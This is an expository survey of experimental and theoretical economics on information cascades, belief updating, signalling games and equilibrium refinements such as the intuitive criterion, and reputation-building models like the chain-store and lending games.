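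Estimates of this kind are less reliable for situations that occurred only a few times. In a web appendix, Weizsäcker repeated the analysis with the rarer situations left out. When he includes only situations that occurred more than ten times, the fitted line shows players contradicting their own signal half the time when that signal is wrong about 75 per cent of the time. When he includes only those that occurred more than 100 times, they do so when the signal is wrong about 66 per cent of the time. The bias remains, but it looks smaller in the situations with more data.

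Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told players how accurate they were. Suppose a signal is right two times in three, but in some rarely reached situation it happened to be wrong in six cases out of ten. On Weizsäcker's measure, the players there should have guessed against it. They could not have known that it had been wrong so often, so the measure counts sensible guesses as mistakes. In four treatments it even implied that the first player, who has seen no one else's guess, should go against her own signal.

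To show that this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how players in a quantal response equilibrium would behave. These players make errors but read the evidence correctly, so they should contradict their signal half the time when it has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. Weizsäcker's measure gave a threshold of 56 or 66 per cent, depending on how error-prone the players were. Using the true accuracies gave 50 per cent.

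They then reran the analysis on a slightly different set of 13 experiments, with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people:

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that own signal is wrong at which half of players contradict it | 68% | 61% |
| Same, as odds | about 2.1 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| Best choice made when it was to contradict own signal | 44% | 60% |

The corrected data still reject rational expectations, but the bias cost players fairly little. When they should have followed others, they earned 87 per cent of what they could have, compared with 93 per cent when they should have followed their own signal.

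In a large experiment with almost 20,000 observations, the same three economists found that people hardly favoured their own signals. In some designs, people have even made the opposite error, following a handful of identical guesses that should not have outweighed their own precise signals. They would do this if they assumed that every guess in a cascade revealed a new draw.

### Cascades that break and correct themselves

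A cascade among six players has little time to break. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 players at Caltech and UCLA, using balls that indicated the right answer either five or six times in nine. They paid a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. A cascade started in all 322 sequences, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25. Equilibrium predicts one cascade per sequence, whereas the averages ranged from 3.0 to 7.5, and most cascades lasted only a few guesses.

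In 84 per cent of breaks, the player who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. After a correct cascade broke, the next one favoured the wrong urn less than 6 per cent of the time, while more than 21 per cent of wrong cascades that broke were followed by a correct one. Later cascades were therefore right more often than early ones.

Ordinary equilibrium gives no guidance here. Once a cascade has started, a contrary guess has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't be applied to an event of probability zero because it would mean dividing by zero. Quantal response equilibrium solves this by making every guess possible. If a player thinks that urn A has probability π, she guesses B with probability

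1 / (1 + exp(λ(2π − 1)))

Suppose λ is 6, close to the 6.12 that Goeree and colleagues estimated, and the odds on A are 4 to 1 before a player draws. If she draws a, π is 8/9 and she guesses B about 1 per cent of the time. If she draws b, π is 2/3 and she guesses B about 12 per cent of the time, because the mistake lowers her expected payoff by less. A guess of B is therefore good evidence that she drew b, and it cuts the odds on A from 4 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. A guess of A raises them slightly, to about 4.2 to 1. Every guess carries some information, so the group keeps learning, and in the model its beliefs eventually settle on the right urn.

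When the evidence was evenly balanced, 85 per cent of players went with their own ball, but the basic model predicts 50 per cent. Goeree and colleagues changed the model so that players count their own ball as α balls, and estimated α at 2.46. This improved the fit far more than allowing players to misjudge how often others made errors. A model that mixes random guessers with players who reason about them fitted about as well as the basic model, and adding α improved its fit too.

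### Grether's formula

An α of 2.46 could mean that people give too much weight to their own ball or too little to everyone else's guesses. We can't tell which from guesses alone, and the way people update when there are no other players helps explain why.

Psychologists began testing this in the 1960s. In an example by Ward Edwards, one urn has 70 per cent red chips and the other 70 per cent blue. Someone draws twelve chips from one of them, and eight are red. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 per cent, but the correct answer is 97. In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a formula that measures such errors:

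posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. Bayes' rule is the case c = d = 1. If c is below 1, people infer too little from new evidence, and if d is below 1, they give too little weight to what they knew before. Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, so researchers can estimate c and d by ordinary regression. In Edwards's example the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30. An answer of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1, which gives c = 0.32.

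That is typical. In experiments that start from even odds and pay for accuracy, c averages about 0.38. It is lower for large samples, because people attend to the proportion of red chips and give too little weight to the sample size. For a single chip, c is about 0.86, fairly close to Bayes' rule. Estimates of d are usually below 1 as well.

The same rule applies to a player in Anderson and Holt's game who has drawn b, with the odds implied by the earlier guesses, G to 1 on A, as her prior. She should guess A if G^d is greater than 2^c, so her guess depends only on the ratio c/d. Doubling both powers would make her more confident but wouldn't change her guess. With c/d = 1 she switches to A when the odds on A, after correctly counting her own ball, reach 1 to 1. With c/d = 2 she waits until they reach 2 to 1, roughly Weizsäcker's figure. The corrected figure from Jena implies a ratio of about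 1.6, and Goeree and colleagues' α corresponds to 2.46. These conversions are rough because the pooled experiments used signals of varying accuracy.

The evidence on single chips suggests that the ratio of 2 comes from a low power on other people's guesses, d, rather than a high power on one's own ball, c. If c is about 0.86, d must be only 0.43. On that account, players who follow their own signal discount it a little and discount others' guesses much more, so they are not overconfident about their own signal.

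### Errors in reading other people

Foroughifar (2021), in *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, tested this with 151 people in Toronto. In one part of the experiment, a participant saw a ball from one of two boxes and guessed which box it came from. In the other part, she saw only the guess of an earlier participant, the "neighbour", who had seen a ball. If the neighbour guesses sensibly, the two kinds of evidence are equivalent, so she should copy the guess. Participants earned 12 dollars for each correct answer in two randomly chosen rounds.

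People went against the ball 4.9 per cent of the time and against the neighbour's guess 11.2 per cent of the time. The first figure is a pure error of updating or choice. The gap between them must come from reading the neighbour, and Foroughifar varied what people knew about the neighbour to see what would close it:

| What the participant saw | Went against the guess |
|---|---|
| Neighbour's guess | 14.5% |
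| Guess, with the neighbour's age, sex and education | 14.1% |
| Guess of a program whose rule she knew | 9.4% |
| Guess and the neighbour's ball | about the same as when alone |

So more than half of the errors in the plain version seem to come from doubt about how a stranger turns a ball into a guess. This doubt was excessive, because neighbours rarely erred and, with similar boxes, doing the opposite would be better only if a neighbour were wrong more than half the time. A program with a known rule helped here, whereas most of Ivanov and colleagues' overbidders bid as before against a program that copied their own bids. An urn player who knows the rule has one easy step left, but a bidder still has to think through what winning would mean. The program in the urn game didn't remove the whole gap, and some participants said afterwards that they mistrusted it.

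To separate wrong beliefs from bad choices, Foroughifar also asked people after every guess how likely they thought it was to be right. People were not paid for these answers, but paid answers in a pilot study were not significantly different.

### Beliefs before and after the evidence

If people underweight others' guesses because they are unsure what the guesses mean, they should give less weight to any earlier information that is vague. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a task without other players. The researchers showed 118 students a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds, then picked one square at random. Each student stated the chance that it was white, saw the result of a test that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and stated the chance again.

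A student who thinks the grid has either 30 or 50 white squares, with equal probability, should update exactly as if she were sure it had 40, because the average is the same. But students gave less weight to the prior and more to the test when they had only glimpsed the grid. All of them did the quick version first, so practice may account for part of the difference. About 27 per cent of updates went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the data behind any average estimate of c and d are fairly noisy.

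Other people's judgements usually come without a stated accuracy, and Grether's formula may fit them less well than it fits balls drawn from urns. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 Americans. Each participant looked at a photograph of a face and stated the chance that the person was over 21. An AI system then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and the participant could revise her answer. Half of the participants also learned how accurate the system was.

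Under Grether's formula with fixed powers, advice should move people most when they are unsure. Advice that triples the odds, for example, moves a belief of 50 per cent to 75 per cent, but a belief of 5 per cent only to about 14 per cent. Participants instead moved furthest when the advice contradicted a firm belief, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed what they already thought. On average, the advice "over 21" stopped changing participants' beliefs once they already put the chance of that at about 62 per cent. The same patterns appeared in the group that knew the system's accuracy.

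Two other models predicted the answers better. In one, people move a fixed share of the way towards some belief that agrees with the advice. In the other, they move part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with it, so someone who already agrees does not move. Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped devise the second model, so a test by others would be useful. It also fits some people better than others, since fewer than half of the participants individually showed a clear point beyond which they stopped updating.

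## Actions that signal a hidden type

In a signalling game, unlike in the urn games, a player may have reason to mislead whoever is watching, because she cares what the watcher concludes. This player, the sender, knows her own type and takes an action. The receiver starts with only the prior probabilities of her possible types. He sees the action, revises his beliefs and chooses a reply that affects them both. In the standard example, Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, a worker knows her own ability, but a firm sees only how much schooling she got before it offers a wage. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, distinguishes signalling games, in which the sender's action directly affects at least one player's payoff, from "cheap talk" games, in which her message has no such effect.

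### Beliefs after an action nobody takes

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium of such a game consists of an action for each type, a reply to every possible action, and a belief for the receiver after every possible action. Each type's action must be her best one given the replies, and each reply must be the receiver's best one given his belief. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies:

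μ(t | m) = p(t) q(m | t) / Σ p(t′) q(m | t′)

Here p(t) is the prior probability of type t, q(m | t) is the probability that type t takes action m, and the sum runs over all types. In a separating equilibrium every type acts differently, so the receiver learns the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium all types act alike, so his belief stays at the prior. In other equilibria, an action reveals something about her type but not everything.

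If no type ever takes action m, the sum is zero and the receiver can't apply Bayes' rule, as with a guess that breaks a cascade. He may then believe anything. His belief still matters because it determines how he would reply, and fear of that reply may be the only reason nobody takes the action.

### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, made the problem famous with a story about breakfast. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. She has beer or quiche, and the receiver, who has watched her eat, decides whether to fight her. She gains 1 for the breakfast she likes, which is beer if she is strong and quiche if she is weak, and 2 for avoiding a fight:

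| Sender's payoff | Receiver fights | Receiver does not fight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, quiche | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, beer | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, quiche | 1 | 3 |

The receiver wants to fight only a weak sender. Suppose that he fights whenever he thinks weakness more likely than strength.

The types can't separate. If only weak senders ate quiche, the receiver would fight anyone who ate it, and a weak sender would switch to beer and get 2 instead of 1. If only weak senders drank beer, they would get 0 and could get 3 by switching. Both kinds of pooling are possible, though:

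- Everyone drinks beer. The receiver still thinks the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and does not fight, so strong types get 3 and weak types get 2. If he saw quiche he would think the sender was probably weak and fight, so a weak type who switched would get 1.
- Everyone eats quiche. Again there is no fight, and strong types get 2 and weak types 3. If the receiver saw beer he would think the sender was probably weak and fight, so a strong type who switched would get 1.

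The second equilibrium depends on the odd belief that beer is a sign of weakness. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion excludes it. The weak type already gets 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer, whatever the receiver did. The strong type gets 2 from quiche and could get 3 from beer. So if the receiver sees someone drink beer, he should conclude that she is strong and leave her alone. Strong types would then switch to beer, so the equilibrium fails. The beer equilibrium passes the same test, because only the weak type could gain by switching to quiche, and the receiver is therefore right to fight someone who eats it.

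### Stiglitz's objection

This argument revises the receiver's belief about beer drinkers but not about quiche eaters. If strong types switched to beer, only weak types would still eat quiche. The receiver should then fight anyone who eats quiche, so weak types would do better to order beer too, and beer would no longer prove strength. Cho and Kreps credited this objection to Joseph Stiglitz and conceded that their criterion "is not completely intuitive". The objection matters little in the breakfast game, because both types end up ordering beer and the receiver does not fight.

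The criterion matters more in Spence's model. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) uses a version in which a low-ability worker produces 1 and a high-ability worker produces 2. An amount m of education costs a low-ability worker m and a high-ability worker m/2, and firms pay what they expect a worker to produce. Suppose that one worker in a hundred has low ability. If nobody studies, everyone earns 1.99. A low-ability worker who got 0.015 of education could net at most 1.985, which is less than 1.99, while a high-ability worker could net 1.9925. The criterion therefore requires firms to treat this small amount of education as proof of high ability, and the pooling equilibrium fails.

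In the equilibrium that survives, high-ability workers get 1 unit of education, just enough that low-ability workers gain nothing by copying them. High-ability workers net 1.5 and low-ability workers net 1, so both are worse off than if nobody had studied. The criterion selects this equilibrium however rare low-ability workers are.

Zeng's alternative compares whole equilibria. A firm that meets a worker without education considers which equilibrium she is more likely to be playing. If both types prefer the one in which nobody studies, the firm concludes that she is playing that one. In games like Spence's, this method selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type. In the example, that means no education when fewer than half of workers have low ability, and separation when more than half do. An older proposal by George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite also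 compares equilibria, but in these games it typically leaves several possible.

In the experiment in *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms knew their own worth and could burn money to impress investors. The logic of the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone, which is roughly where Zeng's approach and the criterion disagree. The criterion also does not always favour separation. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), borrowers differ in how much they lose by defaulting, and the criterion leaves only equilibria in which they all offer the same interest rate.

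### The same refinement, right and wrong

In 1992 Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt published an experiment based on Spence's game. Two workers in three had high ability. Each worker chose whether to invest in education, and an employer who saw this choice gave her a challenging job or a dull one. Both types of worker preferred the challenging job. The employer earned 125 for giving the challenging job to a high-ability worker or the dull job to a low-ability one, and 75 otherwise.

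Both pooling outcomes are equilibria, with employers giving the challenging job to workers who do what everyone does and the dull job to anyone who doesn't. If everyone skips, a low-ability worker gets 140 and could get at most 100 by investing, while a high-ability worker gets 120 and could get 140. The intuitive criterion therefore excludes skipping, just as it excludes quiche. Course slides by Wang (2025), in *Signaling*, give the results:

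| Rounds | High-ability workers who invested | Low-ability workers who invested | Challenging job after investing | Dull job after skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 74% |
| 5–8 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 9–12 | 100% | 75% | 98% | 60% |

At first, workers of different ability mostly chose different actions, and play then moved towards the intuitive equilibrium. Play was less orderly when the experimenters suggested the replies that belong to the other equilibrium. In rounds 5 to 8, 75 per cent of high-ability workers invested, and only a third of employers gave investors the challenging job.

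Brandts and Holt then changed the payoffs but kept the same two equilibria, and the criterion still excluded the same one. This time, in the second half of two sessions, each with 12 people and 12 rounds, 49 of 72 pairs ended with the excluded outcome, in which the worker skipped and got the challenging job. These counts come from Hideo Suehiro's *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化* (末廣, 2007), a Japanese review of signalling experiments.

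Suehiro explains both results by how play began. A worker who doesn't yet know how employers will react might think each job equally likely whatever she does. With that belief, a high-ability worker in the first game does better by investing and a low-ability worker by skipping. The payoffs in the second game reverse this. A high-ability worker who invested got 190 with the challenging job but only 10 with the dull one, while skipping gave her 160 or 100. A low-ability worker got 190 or 10 from skipping and 160 or 100 from investing. In the first six rounds, 61 per cent of high-ability workers skipped and 52 per cent of low-ability workers invested.

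Employers gave the challenging job to 85 per cent of workers who skipped and 45 per cent of those who invested. At those rates a low-ability worker could expect about 164 from skipping and 127 from investing, so she did better by switching to skipping. A high-ability worker could expect only about 91 from investing, so she did better to keep skipping, and both types ended up making the same choice.

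The employers' early suspicion of investors was mistaken. Only 11 of the first 31 investors had low ability, so the challenging job was the employers' better choice on average. But the suspicion discouraged high-ability workers from investing, and in the second half 9 of the remaining 16 investors had low ability. This made the dull job the better choice and the belief behind the unintuitive equilibrium correct.

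Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, repeated the exercise with new games. They again found that payoff changes that left the equilibria unchanged altered how play adjusted. With some payoffs, the less refined equilibrium was more common.

### Stronger refinements

Theorists have proposed criteria stricter than the intuitive one. "Divinity", for example, requires the receiver to lean towards the type that would gain from the unexpected action under more of his possible replies. Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, designed a series of games, each with one equilibrium that passes a given test and one that fails it but passes the test before. Senders had two equally likely types and three messages, and receivers had three replies. Groups of six, mostly students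 at Caltech, Pennsylvania and Arizona, played each game for ten rounds with random partners. The table compares the first five rounds with the last five, using the figures published in 1994 as Wang gives them:

| Test | Passed | Failed | Neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian | 61% → 71% | 13% → 24% | 26% → 5% |
| Intuitive | 53% → 68% | 13% → 4% | 34% → 28% |
| Divine | 28% → 38% | 16% → 8% | 56% → 54% |
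| Universally divine | 31% → 27% | 36% → 36% | 33% → 37% |

The two simplest tests predict behaviour fairly well, but the row for the strictest test shows no tendency at all. Because the tests are nested, the last two games also have an intuitive equilibrium, yet people often reached no equilibrium in those games. The intuitive criterion's success in its own game therefore doesn't generalise to how people play other games.

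In that game, the sender's payoffs in the two equilibria were 3 and 2, as in the breakfast game. In the last five rounds, 90 per cent of the type that preferred the intuitive equilibrium sent that equilibrium's message, but only half of the other type did. Banks and colleagues often saw senders choose the message from whichever equilibrium paid their own type more, so the types separated where theory predicted pooling. Receivers mostly gave the equilibrium reply to equilibrium messages, so the departures came mainly from the senders.

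### Deterring a competitor

David Cooper, Susan Garvin and John Kagel (1997) studied a game in which a monopolist has high or low costs with equal probability and chooses an output from 1 to 7. A second firm sees the output but not the costs, and decides whether to enter the market. It earns 250 by staying out, 300 by entering against a high-cost monopolist and 74 by entering against a low-cost one. If it learns nothing about costs from the output, entering earns 187 on average, so it stays out. If output had no effect on entry, a high-cost monopolist would choose 2 and a low-cost one 4.

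The game has seven equilibria without randomising. In five of them both types choose the same output, anywhere from 1 to 5, and in the other two the high-cost type chooses 2 and the low-cost type 6 or 7. The intuitive criterion leaves three, so it makes no single prediction. Twelve people at a time played 36 rounds with random partners, and some of them came back for another 36:

| Rounds | High-cost, output 2 | High-cost, output 4 | Low-cost, output 4 | Entry after 2 | Entry after 4 |
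|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New players, 1–12 | 69% | 21% | 76% | 57% | 13% |
| New players, 13–24 | 50% | 36% | 86% | 64% | 10% |
| New players, 25–36 | 38% | 47% | 91% | 64% | 9% |
| Returning players, 1–12 | 41% | 55% | 100% | 59% | 3% |
| Returning players, 13–24 | 28% | 68% | 98% | 91% | 6% |
| Returning players, 25–36 | 23% | 69% | 98% | 70% | 6% |

Monopolists began by choosing outputs as if there were no entrant. Given the early entry rates, a high-cost monopolist could expect to earn about 287 from an output of 2 and 372 from an output of 4. Over dozens of rounds, most high-cost players learned to copy the low-cost ones.

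In another treatment entry paid 500 or 200, depending on the monopolist's costs, so a competitor would enter unless it was sure that those costs were low. This makes pooling impossible. A low-cost monopolist has to produce 6 to prove its type, because at 5 a high-cost one would still gain a little by imitating it. Play again drifted towards 4 at first, and low-cost monopolists moved to 6 only after competitors had learned to enter at 4. According to Suehiro, 81 per cent of low-cost monopolists produced 6 in the last 12 of 72 rounds, but only half of high-cost monopolists had gone back to 2. Play reached an equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion, but very slowly.

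### Learning what an unusual action means

These results suggest that beliefs about rare actions come from what people saw before the actions became rare. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, by Christopher Anderson and Colin Camerer, turned this idea into a model that researchers can fit to each round's choices. Brandts and Holt's account correctly predicted the direction of switching but not its speed. A broader model did better. It assumes that people also learn from the payoffs of actions they did not take, but give those payoffs only about half the weight of payoffs they received.

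Learning can also stop too early. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) reports an experiment in which senders chose "In" or "Out". A sender who always chooses Out never sees how receivers treat her type when it chooses In, so she can go on wrongly fearing their response. If the experimenter redraws types every round, the sender also gets experience as the other type. The theory predicts that mistaken choices of Out can persist only when types are fixed, and the results supported this.

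Learning algorithms can also depend on their starting points. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) trained four standard learning algorithms on small signalling games. When each player had a single best choice in equilibrium, the algorithms usually found it. But in games with several pooling equilibria, the results of three of the four depended on where they started.

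People sometimes take signalling into account from the start. Suehiro describes a 2007 experiment by Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund in which one person knew whether a public project had low, middling or high value and chose first whether to contribute. When the value was middling, she would have earned more by keeping her money unless her choice influenced the second person's. Yet 75 per cent of first movers contributed at that value in the first round, and second movers rewarded them, as the only equilibrium predicts. The first mover's choice was obvious for the other two values, so she only had to work out the middling case.

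Suehiro also defends the intuitive criterion against these experiments. The criterion applies to players who already understand which equilibrium they are in and must judge an action they have never seen, whereas employers in the second Brandts and Holt game had seen 31 investors. The experiments may therefore be better evidence about how players adjust than about the criterion's logic. This defence seems fair, but it leaves the criterion of little use for predicting what people do in any game they have learned by playing.

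### Receivers who infer too little

Learning explains how senders adjust, but receivers may also misread what is in front of them. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extended cursed equilibrium, the model of bidders who neglect what winning implies, to games played in stages. After each action, a player's belief becomes

new belief = c × old belief + (1 − c) × Bayesian posterior

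With c = 0 this is Bayes' rule, and with c = 1 she learns nothing from what others do. The probability she gives any type never falls below c times its previous value, even after an action that nobody was expected to take. The model therefore limits the extreme beliefs that support some pooling equilibria. Eyster and Rabin's original version does not limit these beliefs, because it treats players as choosing complete plans at the start.

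Fong and colleagues applied the model to two of Brandts and Holt's 1993 games, in which a sender of one of two equally likely types chooses message I or S. Each game has one equilibrium in which both types send I and another in which both send S, but only the one in which both send I passes the intuitive criterion. In late rounds, 97 per cent of first-type senders chose I in the first game and none did in the second. Among second-type senders, the shares were 46 and 44 per cent.

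Everyone will send I only if receivers threaten a particular reply to S. The *Supplemental Appendix of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) proves that this reply is worthwhile only if the receiver thinks the first type has a probability of at most 2/7. The prior is 1/2, so a receiver with cursedness c has a belief of at least c/2, and the threat works only if c is at most 4/7. A similar limit of 2/3 applies to everyone sending S in the first game. Above that, receivers give the same reply to both messages. The first type then earns 45 from I and 30 from S in the first game, and the reverse in the second, so she should send I in the first game and S in the second. This matches her behaviour almost perfectly.

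The second type earns 45 from S and 30 from I in both games, so the model predicts that she always sends S, but she sent I nearly half the time. The model correctly predicts that her behaviour barely changes between the games, but it overestimates how often she sends S. Brandts and Holt had already suggested naive receivers to explain these data, so the fit is not an independent test.

Lin and Tan (2025) apply the model to Spence's workers in *Cursed Job Market Signaling*. In the two-type example above, cursed firms would pay educated workers only 1 − c more than uneducated ones, instead of 1 more. Separation would then take 1 − c units of education.

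Cohen and Li's sequential model makes the opposite prediction. In its simplest form, players misread only events they have to imagine, so a receiver who has seen the sender's action should read it correctly.

The limit-pricing game gives some evidence on this. In rounds 13 to 24, no low-cost monopolist among the new players chose an output of 2, so a competitor who knew this should have entered on seeing that output. But 36 per cent of those who saw it stayed out. A cursed competitor would put the chance of high costs at 1 − c/2. She needs that chance to be at least 78 per cent to enter, so she would stay out if c were above about 0.44. Differences in cursedness between players would produce such a split, but so would ordinary noise, because entering was worth only 50 more than staying out and a player who had met few monopolists could not be sure what an output of 2 meant.

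## Building a reputation over repeated play

Most of the signalling experiments paired people at random each round, so a sender could not build up a history with anyone. When later opponents can see a player's earlier actions, each action also affects what they will believe about her type, so she may accept a loss now to keep them uncertain.

### The chain-store problem

Reinhard Selten posed the standard problem in 1978. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town, one after another, a competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the chain store can fight it with low prices or give way and share the market. Kreps and Wilson use these payoffs, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1:

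| | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a |
| Competitor enters, store gives way | b | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

In the last town, the store has no later competitors to scare off, so it will give way and the competitor will enter. In the second-to-last town, a fight can't change what happens in the last, so the store gives way there too. The same reasoning works back to the first town. The store therefore never fights, however many branches it has, even though fighting early competitors seems an obvious way to scare off later ones.

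Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability p that the store is a tough type that prefers fighting to giving way. Only the store knows its type, but competitors see everything that happened in earlier towns. The solution is a sequential equilibrium, a slightly stricter version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

If a competitor expects a fight with probability f, its expected payoff from entering is b − f, so it stays out when f is at least b. In the last town only a tough store fights, so the competitor stays out when p ≥ b.

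Now suppose two towns are left and p is below b. If an ordinary store always gave way, a fight would prove that it was tough and deter the last competitor, so an ordinary store would want to fight. If it always fought, a fight would prove nothing, the last competitor would enter, and the fight would have been a waste. So it must fight some of the time, with a probability s that leaves the last competitor exactly at the threshold b after a fight:

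p / (p + (1 − p)s) = b

The bottom of this fraction is the total probability of a fight, which must therefore be p/b. The competitor in the second-to-last town stays out if p/b ≥ b, or p ≥ b². Repeating the step gives a threshold of bⁿ with n towns left. When p is below bⁿ⁻¹, the ordinary store fights with probability

s = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹)

and a fight raises the competitors' belief to exactly bⁿ⁻¹. When p is above that level, it fights for certain.

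Kreps and Wilson trace the case where b is 0.5 and p starts at 0.1:

| Towns left | Belief that deters entry | Belief on arrival | Competitor | Ordinary store, if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.1 | Stays out | Always fights |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.1 | Stays out | Fights 78% of the time |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | Enters | Fights 33% of the time |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 after a fight | Indifferent | Fights 33% of the time |
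| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 after another fight | Indifferent | Gives way |

An indifferent competitor stays out with probability 1/a. This makes the ordinary store indifferent as well, because it loses 1 now by fighting and gets a 1/a chance of earning a in the next town.

With more than five towns, the early competitors all stay out. The threshold shrinks so quickly that a one-in-a-thousand chance of toughness deters entry when more than ten towns remain. If p is zero, the store earns nothing in any town.

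Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also found, using models with more institutional detail, that fighting an early competitor can be rational even when it loses money in that market, because it deters others.

The result depends on what competitors would believe after events that should never happen, as in the breakfast game. Kreps and Wilson treat any failure to fight as proof that the store is ordinary. They also rule out equilibria in which a fight makes competitors think the store is less likely to be tough, which leaves an essentially unique path of play.

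Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that reputation can matter even when all the competitors know the store is ordinary, as long as this is not common knowledge. Each competitor then expects the store to fight to impress the others. Selten's argument therefore requires every competitor to know that the store is ordinary, to know that the others know it, and so on, which is a strong assumption about real firms.

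### Lending to a borrower who may be honest

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game of the same structure. One borrower faces eight bankers in turn. Each banker decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or defaults. Bankers see what happened to earlier loans.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs, in an experimental currency, for the sessions where a borrower had a 33 per cent chance of being honest. A banker got 40 from a repaid loan, −100 from a default and 10 from not lending. An ordinary borrower got 150 from defaulting, 60 from repaying and 10 without a loan. Honest borrowers had payoffs that made repaying their best choice, and everyone knew the chance that a borrower was honest.

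A banker should lend if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or 79 per cent. This number plays the part of b, so the belief needed for a loan with n periods left is (11/14)ⁿ. The rest follows as in the chain-store game. The last column adds a further 17 per cent chance that an ordinary borrower behaves honestly:

| Period | Belief needed for a loan | Ordinary borrower repays | With the extra 17% |
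|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 65% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 58% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 44% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |

After many repetitions of the eight-period game, borrowers generally repaid early on and defaulted more and more often towards the end. But they started defaulting later and repaid more often than the theory predicts, and bankers occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted.

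To explain the extra repayment, Camerer and Weigelt supposed that bankers came to the experiment with a "homemade prior", a belief that some borrowers would repay regardless of what the experimenter paid them. They estimated this prior at about 17 per cent, both in sessions with a 33 per cent chance of honest borrowers and in sessions with a 10 per cent chance. They then ran sessions with no honest borrowers, and 17 per cent fitted best there too. They concluded that the theory, with this addition, described behaviour well enough to apply to product markets, labour markets and bargaining.

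Each of the three matching estimates rested on very little data. Camerer and Weigelt found the first period with substantial default and calculated the prior that would make default begin there at the observed rate. Schmidt re-estimated the homemade prior from the last two thirds of each session, using the choices in every period and allowing for random errors. His estimates for Camerer and Weigelt's three designs were 20, 19 and 7 per cent, and those for individual sessions ranged from 7 to 55 per cent.

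The theory still needs some addition like the homemade prior. Without one, it fitted the sessions with no honest borrowers so badly that Schmidt's best estimate treated every decision as a coin toss.

### Changing what borrowers earn

When both sides randomise in equilibrium, each side's probabilities must keep the other indifferent. Borrowers' repayment rates therefore depend on bankers' payoffs, and bankers' lending rates depend on borrowers' payoffs. Oddly, this implies that if defaulting pays less, borrowers should repay exactly as often as before, even though they are less tempted to default, and bankers should lend less often. In the later periods above, an indifferent banker lends 64 per cent of the time, because (150 − 60)/(150 − 10) = 0.64. If a default paid 100 instead of 150, she would lend only 44 per cent of the time.

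Ochs and Neral (1992) tested this theory in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, they got similar results. When they reduced the borrower's payoff from defaulting, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicted. According to Schmidt, the data contradicted the predictions for both bankers and borrowers.

A homemade prior can't fix this. It delays the first defaults and changes how common they are in the first period of randomising, but it doesn't change the response to the borrower's payoffs. Schmidt's estimates of the prior support this conclusion. They are about 6 per cent for Ochs and Neral's first set of payoffs and 30 per cent for their second. People are unlikely to think strangers are five times as honest because the reward for cheating has fallen. More likely, the estimate rises to compensate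 for an error elsewhere in the model.

Ochs and Neral also made the game six periods long, kept each borrower with the same banker throughout, and repaid loans automatically on behalf of honest borrowers. These changes complicate comparisons with Camerer and Weigelt, but they don't affect the comparison between Ochs and Neral's own two sets of payoffs.

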